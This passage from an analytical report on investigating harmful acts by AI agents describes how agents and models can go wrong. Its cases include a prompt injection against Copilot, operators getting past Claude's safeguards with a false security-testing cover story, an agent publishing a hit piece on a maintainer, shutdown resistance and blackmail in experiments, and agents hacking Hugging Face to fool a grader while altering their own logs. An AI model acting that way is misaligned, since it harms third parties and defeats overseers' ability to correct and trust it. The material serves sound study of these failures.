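| Did the operator ask for the act? | The user's prompts and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions | A malicious operator may have given the agent a false cover story. |
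| Did someone else's text redirect the agent? | Emails, web pages, tool descriptions and results that the agent read | The live page may have changed since the agent read it. |
| Did the surrounding software cause the act? | Logs from each component, and a history of recent changes | The company that hosts the model may not have them. |
| How did the agent get access? | Tool permissions, credentials, timestamps and session identifiers | Someone may have stolen the credentials. |
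| How did the agent explain the act at the time? | The reasoning it wrote before acting | The written reasoning may not reflect what produced the act. |

The system prompt matters because users often can't see it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which could easily have looked like a spontaneous malfunction. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

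Even a complete set of instructions won't cover every action. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare this with the law of agency, which applies when one person acts on another's behalf. A human agent has implied authority to do what he reasonably understands the task to require. An agent whose employer tells him to send a document by overnight mail for up to $100 can choose the courier, but if he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may owe the extra $50.

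An investigator can use the idea of implied authority to interpret a vague prompt. "Book me a cheap flight" implies permission to compare airlines, but not to use a stranger's credit card. "Get me their customer list, I don't care how" is much closer to directing a theft, even though it names no method. The comparison with a human agent is limited because software has not agreed to serve an employer and cannot face penalties for misconduct.

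### Tracing an agent to its operator

When the agent belongs to someone else, the investigator has to find the operator before asking for any of these records. Agency law gives third parties some protection by encouraging agents to disclose whom they work for. AI agents often don't, and the victim may have only an account name and an internet address. TechRadar's opinion article argues that the US guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does tell operators to notify victims and share transcripts with them, but that doesn't help if the operator is hostile or doesn't know what its agent did.

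The company that hosts the model, which Chocron and colleagues call the vendor, can see the prompts and the account that sent them, but not what the agent does elsewhere. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the traffic did not identify OpenAI as the source, which became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations. Ordinary methods such as server logs, payment records and court orders can fill this gap, but they require a separate investigation for every incident.

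Chocron and colleagues propose a quicker method. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal called a canary in something the agent will read. The body records when the agent reads the signal, then asks vendors to search their logs from around that time. A vendor that finds the canary can identify the session and the account.

If the operator isn't trying to hide, the canary can be a random reference code in a message. In the team's chat and hacking tests, a simple text search found every code they planted. Codes were less reliable when another AI model summarised web pages before the agent saw them, although the most durable ones still got through more than 60% of the time.

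A criminal can strip out codes or have another model paraphrase everything. To handle this, the team uses properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, the topic or the layout of a page. Each property is common, so the authority plants several at random and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. The figures below are for five planted properties. A match required three of them in conversations and four in the other tests.

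| Test | Found with no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions or pages wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the criminal knows the full list of possible properties and changes any he finds. This nearly defeated the method in conversations, but it can also damage the information the agent needs. In a separate test with six planted properties, it cut an agent's success at hacking challenges from 39% to 17%.

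False matches are a serious problem at scale. If 10,000 innocent conversations are active during the search period, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent matches alongside the one the investigator wants. Planting nine properties and requiring the search to find six lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent matches, but the method then finds the right conversation only 79% of the time. The vendor ranks its matches, which should help, but such a match is still only a lead. A random code is much better evidence if it survives.

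The tests also differ from real investigations because the conversations were synthetic. The false-match rate for hacking was estimated from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The method doesn't work if the operator runs an open model on his own computers, and the authority has to reach the agent while it is still active.

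Tracing an agent to an account also doesn't show who ran it. Criminals using the hacking tool ARTEX stole other people's keys to AI services, so a successful trace could lead to one of their victims. Even when the account holder did run the agent, the trace doesn't show that he told it to do harm.

### Looking for outside instructions

Once investigators know what the agent read, they can look for text that redirected it. A well-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything. The user's prompts would have been innocent, so an investigator who read only those might have concluded that nobody directed the leak.

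Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories don't explain exactly why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or it may have recognised the instructions as malicious and followed them anyway. The activity logs and the model's reasoning could help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the US agencies would count the leak as instructed, because an adversary directed it.

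A suspicious instruction in an agent's input doesn't prove that the instruction caused the act, since the agent might have acted the same way without it. An investigator with access to the model can test this by replaying the session with and without the instruction. Suppose the instruction came in an email. If the agent leaks a file in 45 of 50 replays with the email and in none of 50 without it, the email almost certainly influenced the agent. If the counts are 20 and 18, there is little reason to think the email caused the leak.

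A deliberate backdoor is harder to find because its trigger can look like an ordinary phrase, and a model like the one Betley and colleagues trained seems normal when the trigger is absent. Investigators who suspect a backdoor need the training data and the history of changes to the model, which usually only the developer has.

### Checking the agent's explanation

Investigators should consider an agent's explanation last because they need the other records to check it. Reasoning written before an act can be valuable, as when OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on tests before they did it. But Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating.

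Asking the agent afterwards gives even weaker evidence, because the model produces a new answer based on the question and whatever part of the transcript it can see. A question such as "Did your operator tell you to do this?" suggests an excuse.

The US guidance recommends having people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them. A second model can help search thousands of pages of logs, but even if the two models agree, investigators still need to find the operator's instruction.

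### A directed attack that was mostly automated

The operation that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 shows how little a person may need to do to direct an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

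People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. These choices are strong evidence that people directed the attack. To get past Claude's safeguards, they claimed to work for legitimate security companies and to be testing defences, which suggests they knew Claude would otherwise refuse.

Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort.

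Those percentages depend on what one counts. In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. People contributed between about 1% and 14% of the time in these examples, but made close to 100% of the decisions to go ahead with an attack. The degree of automation is therefore a poor measure of whether a person directed the act, because someone who approves a break-in has directed it even if the approval took two minutes.

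The logs could have misled an investigator who saw only part of them. The group's software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate copies of Claude. A single copy's log might have looked like a routine security test, with a claim that the work was defensive. To check that claim, an investigator would have to ask the target whether it had ordered a test.

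Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including credentials that did not work. An estimate of the damage based only on its notes would therefore have included thefts that never happened.

Outside researchers cannot check much of Anthropic's account. The report contains none of the internet addresses, file fingerprints or other traces of an attack that security companies often publish so that potential victims can search for them. It doesn't name the victims or give the evidence that links the group to China, and it describes only generally how the company estimated the share of the work that was automated. Anthropic also saw only the group's use of Claude, so it could have missed work that people did with other tools. The report is specific about the human approvals, but its attribution to a government is much harder to assess.

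### An agent that attacked a maintainer's reputation

In February 2026 an agent tried to contribute code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The harm was public from the start, but the operator's identity was not. Moth writes in *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected* that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change that it said would make some operations 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request within 40 minutes. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the task was open only to human contributors.

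Within hours, the agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh personally. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He says that the agent, whose owner was unknown, wrote and published it autonomously. He regards this as a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned AI behaviour outside a laboratory.

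Shambaugh could judge the harm well, but he was less able to judge the agent's autonomy because its instructions were unavailable while nobody knew who ran it. Willison (2026) thought that the account was running on OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, and that it was autonomous enough to respond to the rejection with a link to its post. An agent acting alone could have produced that response within a few hours, but in the same time an operator could have seen the rejection, got annoyed and told the agent to write something nasty.

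A third possibility is that the operator gave the agent standing instructions that made such a post likely. For example, he might have told it to defend its work forcefully and publish its opinions without asking him. He would then have directed a style of behaviour without directing this attack.

An operator later came forward, according to the title of one of Shambaugh's follow-up posts. That helps identify who ran the agent, but the operator's word can't settle who directed the agent's post. He has a reason to blame the agent, and even if he is honest, he might be wrong about the effect of instructions he wrote weeks earlier. The best evidence would be the standing instructions, any messages he sent between the rejection and the post, and the model's logs from the same hours. Rerunning the agent without the more aggressive instructions could then show how much they mattered.

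Even if the operator had sent no message, the case might not meet the US definition of a control incident, which requires the agent to breach a limit set by its operator. If this operator had told the agent to publish whatever it liked, the investigator would have to argue that he had implicitly forbidden personal attacks. Shambaugh suffered the same harm whether or not the operator had set that limit.

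### Operators who took the risk

Many operators will fall between a deliberate attacker and a blameless owner because they did not want the harm but removed a safeguard or ignored a warning. Lawyers distinguish such cases by what the person wanted, knew and should have known, though the exact definitions vary between legal systems.

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its bank account, and the agent takes money from a supplier. The manager who set it up acted with intent if he wanted the agent to take the money. In many legal systems, he also counts as intending the result if he knew it was practically certain. He was reckless if he knew there was a serious risk and took it without a good reason, for instance by turning off the approval step to save time after a colleague told him that the agent had tried to take suppliers' money during trials. He was negligent if he did not notice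 the risk but a reasonable manager would have. If he tested the agent properly, kept the approval step and still missed an obscure flaw, he may not be at fault.

The difference between recklessness and negligence often depends on whether a warning reached the person who made the decision. Emails, test reports and records of who changed a setting are therefore better evidence than the damage. Following the US guidance would create more of this evidence, because it recommends a structured risk assessment before each set of runs and a record of the risk that leaders accept when they restart after an incident.

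Near-miss reports are especially good evidence of what an operator knew. If an operator records that its agent almost got out of a test environment and then runs the same test unchanged, it can't plausibly say it never thought of the risk. A badly run company therefore has a reason not to record near-misses, so investigators should be suspicious of an operator that ran thousands of long tasks and reported none.

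Removing a safeguard doesn't prove recklessness, because security testers may have to switch off a model's refusals to find out what it can do, as AISI did in July. Whether they were reckless depends on what they put in place instead, so the lack of live monitoring is a more serious criticism of AISI than the missing filters.

A National Law Review article predicts that the voluntary US practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which would make negligence easier to prove. If most operators restrict an agent's network access to an approved list, an operator that leaves access open will have to explain why. The article also advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations, so that they can keep the reports confidential where the law allows. This is normal legal advice, but it means that outsiders may never see the documents that best show what an operator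 knew.

### Why unauthorised-access law fits badly

Laws against hacking generally require that a person meant to get into the computer. The main offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act apply to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised.

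These rules suit GTG-1002, whose operators picked the targets and approved the intrusions. The operators could not easily avoid responsibility by blaming Claude, since someone who deliberately uses a tool to break in still intends the break-in. The rules fit Anthropic's own incidents poorly. Its staff had told the models that there was no internet access, and apparently believed it, so it is hard to say that they intended to access a stranger's server. The model can't be the defendant, because the law doesn't treat it as a person.

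The US Act's offence of recklessly causing damage fills only part of the gap, because the person must first have accessed the computer intentionally. An operator who releases an agent without meaning it to enter anyone's system may therefore fall outside the offence, however careless he was.

Agency law has a similar problem, since software can't pay damages or be deterred by legal penalties. Riedl and Desai call it the "errant tool" problem when an AI agent goes beyond what its user wanted, and the "bad tool" problem when it helps a malicious person do harm faster or on a larger scale. Hacking law deals reasonably well with bad tools. A civil negligence claim looks more suitable for errant tools, because the victim can sue over the operator's carelessness without proving that anyone intended the break-in.

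### When the answer is late or convenient

Responders often have to act before they know whether a person directed the act. An agent copying a hospital's records needs to be stopped, whoever sent it. The US guidance recommends shutting down the affected run automatically, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials the agent has accessed, and none of these steps depends on intent. Intent does matter when deciding whether to contact the operator, because a careless operator can help stop the agent, while a criminal may use the warning to delete the evidence. This is one reason Chocron and colleagues want vendors not to tell the operator about tracing requests.

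A hostile operator can also blame the agent, and criminals will do so if "the agent did it on its own" becomes a common and believable explanation. They could plant a malicious instruction on a web page, send their agent to read it, and claim that a stranger hijacked the agent. Investigators would then need to find out who created the page and whether the agent had any ordinary reason to visit it.

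An operator's claim that an AI agent acted on its own is easier to test when the operator has complete logs. In GTG-1002, people approved the attacks at several points, and those approvals would contradict such a claim. Missing logs are more ambiguous, because a careless company may have kept none. But if an operator has full records for every week except the week of the act, the gap is evidence against the claim.

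Developers can make a similar excuse by blaming the technology, and models do behave in ways their developers can't fully explain. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. That may well be true, but a developer that can't predict how its changes will combine can still test the combined model before release and limit what the model has access to. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders, so when a developer says that nobody could have known, an investigator should ask for the change history and the pre-release test results.

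## Explaining an act that nobody directed

Once an investigator has ruled out the operator and any outside attacker, four main explanations remain. The agent may have made an error, such as deleting the wrong folder because it lost track of where it was working. It may have misread an instruction and thought the act was allowed. It may have understood the rules and broken them because that helped with its assigned task. Or it may have had a harmful goal that nobody gave it and that it would pursue in other tasks too.

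These explanations predict different things when someone repeats the task or changes part of it.

| Explanation | Same task, repeated | Rule made clearer | Permitted way to succeed added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | The failures differ from run to run. | Little changes. | The agent may still blunder. |
| Misread instruction | The same act recurs. | The act stops. | The act may continue, because the agent still thinks it is allowed. |
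| Assigned goal, forbidden means | The aim stays the same, though the route may vary. | The act becomes rarer, but another forbidden route may replace it. | The act mostly stops. |
| Harmful goal of its own | The same kind of harm recurs. | The act continues, or the agent hides it better. | The harm continues, though it no longer helps with the task. |

Real cases can combine these explanations. An agent under strong pressure to finish a task may interpret an unclear rule in whichever way lets it continue. It has then partly misread the rule and partly used a forbidden means to finish.

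### Clarifying one instruction

The easiest test is to change one sentence of the prompt and run the task again. Researchers used this test in a 2025 dispute over models that interfered with their own shutdown. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. OpenAI's o3 did this often, and sometimes even when Palisade had told it in advance to allow the shutdown.

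*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, attributes the resistance to shutdown to unclear instructions rather than a survival instinct. The researchers read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the test and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The prompt told it to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared, and the same wording eliminated it in o3 and o4-mini. When they removed the conflict by asking the models to shut down only after finishing, the models always complied.

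A model that complies in all 100 runs could still have a true resistance rate of up to 3%. The bigger difficulty is that two of the four explanations predict the same result. A model that had misread the prompt would stop resisting once the prompt was clear. So would a model that had understood the prompt but gave more weight to finishing the problems, until someone told it that shutdown came first.

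One reader of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* didn't think the original instructions were very ambiguous, arguing that someone taking a maths quiz who had been told to let anybody take their pen on request wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, many players will assume that getting around the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning often treated the shutdown notice this way.

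Another commenter thought the dispute missed the point, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. A model that reasons well about its task will therefore tend to resist shutdown whether or not it cares about surviving, which AI theorists call instrumental convergence. The commenter thought the extra sentence in the prompt had suppressed only one instance of this reasoning, and predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have worked because the prompt had to mention shutdown specifically. A defender of the DeepMind interpretation agreed that the general instruction would probably fail, but said the only reason was that the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

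That concession matters because operators can't list every forbidden act in advance. But as the defender pointed out, if a model takes its goals from the prompt, whoever writes the prompt can restrict them, which would be much harder with a goal the model carries from one task to the next.

According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Palisade concludes that resistance may arise in some leading systems in some situations and may be difficult to eliminate there. The paper itself is more sceptical, and suggests that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models it tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Palisade's claim is compatible with DeepMind's result, which covered three models in one environment. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, which reports a small one-week replication, proposes a useful next experiment that would keep the instruction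 clear while raising the stakes or changing the shutdown mechanism. If resistance came back, ambiguous wording would no longer explain it.

Ambiguity is also a weaker explanation for one of Anthropic's results. In one version of its blackmail experiment, Anthropic removed the model's explicit goal and said that the replacement system would have the same aims. Most of the models still blackmailed the executive. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others questioned the description of the replacement. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. This is some of the more direct evidence for a goal that no prompt supplied, though Anthropic designed the scenario to put the models under pressure.

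### Repeating the run without changing it

An investigator can also repeat the task exactly and see whether the agent fails in the same way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives a way to measure this, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the inconsistent part, such as choosing a different wrong answer each time. The paper uses "error-incoherence" to mean variance's share of the total error. It predicts that failures that come mostly from bias will look like the pursuit of a wrong objective, while those that come mostly from variance will look like industrial accidents.

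Suppose two models each behave properly in 2 runs out of 10. One takes the same forbidden step in the other 8, while the other fails in 8 different ways. To apply the formula, give each possible outcome its own coordinate, which is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. If q is the share of proper runs and f₁, f₂ and so on are the shares of each kind of failure, then

bias² = (1 − q)² + f₁² + f₂² + …

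variance = 1 − q² − f₁² − f₂² − …

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forbidden step in 8 runs | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 20% |
| Eight different failures | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.60 | 55% |

The models fail equally often, but the first model's failures look far more systematic. An investigator would want many more than ten runs, because these shares are unreliable when failures are rare.

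*The Hot Mess of AI* found that models' errors became less consistent the longer they spent reasoning or acting, even after it controlled for task difficulty. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in an artificial environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. The paper connects these findings to Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. If this holds for future systems, their failures will look more like accidents than deliberate plans.

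That conclusion calls for caution because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and this share can rise while the model improves. If bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the share from variance rises from 50% to 75%, even though both kinds of error have decreased. Errors that aren't systematic can also do serious damage.

The result also depends on what counts as the same failure. Suppose all eight failures in the second row are different ways of getting the answers to a test. If the investigator records them as eight acts, 55% of the error comes from variance. If she records them as one aim, the figure drops to 20%, the same as for the first model. Investigators should therefore do the calculation twice, once for the acts and once for what the acts would have achieved.

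Consistency mainly helps rule out random error. A model that takes the same forbidden step in 8 runs out of 10 probably isn't doing so by chance, but it could still be misreading the same sentence each time.

### Reading the reasoning and the internals

An agent's written reasoning often contains an explanation of the act, but the explanation isn't always reliable, as the case of Mythos 5 showed. It is more convincing when the model had no incentive to disguise its reasons, or when the explanation correctly predicts what the model will do under changed conditions. If an agent writes that it is breaking a rule because the task is impossible, the investigator can give it a task that is possible and see whether it still breaks the rule.

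Researchers can also look inside the model. They record its internal activity while it handles examples of, say, honest and deceptive answers, and train a simple detector to tell the two apart. They can then run the detector on the incident. But it may respond to the topic of deception as well as the act, so it could go off when a model is reading about fraud or working out how to avoid it. Even an accurate detector shows only that a pattern was present. To show that the pattern caused the act, researchers would have to suppress it, rerun the task and find that the act became rarer, without making the model worse at everything else.

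Both methods require access to the model, which outsiders may not get. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible. This was sensible containment, but it meant that the outside investigators, who could read what the agents had written, could not question or rerun the model that had written most of it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in began with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks unintentionally have no solution, because the weakness can't be used in an attack.

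OpenAI ran the test to measure how capable its models were at their most dangerous, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and most of the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

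From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. It meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, but they shared an internal store of software packages. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. Roughly 1,200 eventually joined and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

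On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's systems, and about 700 took part in the attack. They obtained more credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

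Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected a separate attack by agents on the company's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already revoked them, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The two companies compared other traces and realised on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack a week after it ended, and only because agents had gone on to attack OpenAI too.

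### Why the agents did it

Early accounts suggested that the agents barely understood what they were doing. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that they might not have considered their actions cheating. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The August investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies AI risk, makes the first part hard to believe. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the intended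 task, so the agents whose reasoning they examined had not simply misread an instruction. Plain error doesn't explain the attack either, since hundreds of agents cooperated for days on highly skilled work.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to reward hacking, combined with impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents, and says that the agents looked for solutions online. Its best evidence is that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved, though these made up only 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This is what we would expect if agents resorted to forbidden means when permitted ones failed. But agents with hard tasks also worked for longer, which gave them more time to discover the board, so the figure probably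 overstates the effect of impossibility alone.

Wijk and colleagues describe the motive slightly differently. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it, so they did not need to steal answers. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show how the grader worked. The investigators' AI assistants classified 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

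In Redwood's summary, Greenblatt (2026) also says the cheating came first, with the agents finding a universal cheat within four hours and then working together for days to get the grader to accept it. OpenAI had not set up the grader they were trying to fool, so they could have passed by just submitting the flag.

An agent trying to solve its task would have had no use for a fake solution. These agents were pursuing a passing score, which is a slightly different goal from the one OpenAI assigned. "Forbidden means" is still the best of the four explanations, as long as the goal it refers to is the score.

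Some of the behaviour doesn't fit even that explanation. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help others. One agent with a large remaining budget appears to have agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to. Nobody had asked the agents to help with other agents' tasks, and doing so could not improve their own scores. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training in which models worked together through an official tool. If so, the agents had learned a general tendency that their operator had not requested for this task. That tendency is well short of a harmful goal, but it shows that models can bring motives to a task that are not in the prompt.

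The agents showed little sign of wanting to damage Hugging Face. One chose not to restart or delete the company's machines for ethical reasons, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under a pretext. One agent that read about the attack called it malicious and declined to take part. But such restraint was rare. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

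After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models would attack outside systems during the same kind of exercise. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than a factor of 100 when OpenAI used the software and standing instructions from its products. That supports the view that the agents would follow a clear enough limit. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so it's unclear which caused the drop. The agents had also already ignored one explicit rule about how to solve the task.

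### How far to trust the investigations

Wijk and colleagues had better evidence than most outside investigators get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, and they spent six days at the company. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to search and summarise them. These summarising agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. The published account may therefore be too charitable about the original agents' motives, or may exaggerate how well they coordinated.

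In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent also tampered with the log of its actions so that it differed from what the agent did. All the cases the investigators found were small tests. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they assumed the grader would not read it. The reasoning is therefore somewhat better evidence than the log.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and could remove confidential material from the report, although the investigators say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, which could take weeks or months. So far only OpenAI has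 looked into this. It found that both cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common during training that contributed to the research model, and that some of this behaviour had earned rewards. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The criticism is fair about the scope, though the investigators also say that OpenAI gave them more data when they asked.

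### What "rogue" leaves out

People at OpenAI made many of the decisions that led to the attack on Hugging Face. They trained a model for persistence, gave it tasks that might be impossible, removed its usual safeguards and connected it to a service that other agents could write to. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the episode a "rogue AI incident", but "rogue" makes it sound as though the models escaped despite every reasonable precaution.

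OpenAI also had warnings and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), missed or failed to act on some of them. Agents first used the shared store to exchange messages in May. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team observed both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, agents overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how significant the messages were. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the tests resumed.

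OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Whether the staff were careless in the legal sense would depend on what each of them knew. Their decisions explain how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, and the agents' goals explain why they used the opportunity. An investigation needs both explanations, because calling the agents "rogue" leaves out the staff's decisions, and missing safeguards alone don't explain why the agent that saw the same opportunity declined it.

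### The danger of a good anecdote

The transcripts from Hugging Face are full of lines that sound human. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, and readers will find it hard not to picture somebody excited. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, warns researchers about this temptation. It compares 1970s attempts to teach language to apes with research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

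The best-known anecdote from that period is about Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. One observation can't settle which, however striking it is. A collection of the most striking observations is worse evidence, because it leaves out the times she signed something meaningless.

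Summerfield and colleagues want researchers who study scheming to avoid these mistakes. An investigator can do so by stating what each explanation predicts before reading the transcripts, and by counting the cases that don't fit. The investigation at Hugging Face partly meets this standard. Its claim that the agents cared about the grader rests on a count, on what the agents did for days, and on quotations. Its account of their altruism relies more on selected examples, many of which AI assistants chose.

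*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is an attempt to compile anecdotes about AI scheming into a dataset. The team, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI along with signs of trouble and included an image or a shared conversation. An AI model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which scheming or something like it was more plausible than a mundane explanation. After merging duplicates, the team had 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

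The scoring instructions required the model to classify unclear cases as mundane mistakes rather than scheming, and to choose the lower score when two seemed plausible. On a sample of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human experts agreed with each other.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so growing talk about scheming can't explain the whole increase. But the count isn't adjusted for how many people were using AI agents or how long the agents worked unsupervised, and both could have grown quickly over five months. The incidents also didn't have to involve deception, since an agent that openly ignored an instruction could qualify.

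Most of the cases were also close to the threshold. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off one point higher would have left 182. Only the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, scored 8, and none scored higher. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that the agent's owner later shared its system prompt, which was not explicitly designed to produce such behaviour. This makes it less likely that the owner directly instructed the agent to attack him.

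A cautious scorer can reject weak evidence but can't rerun the task. A screenshot might show an agent deleting files after its user told it not to, but nobody can tell from it whether the agent misread the instruction or decided that the job mattered more. *Scheming in the wild* is therefore better at finding cases worth testing in an experiment than at explaining them.

### Does ordinary error explain less as models improve?

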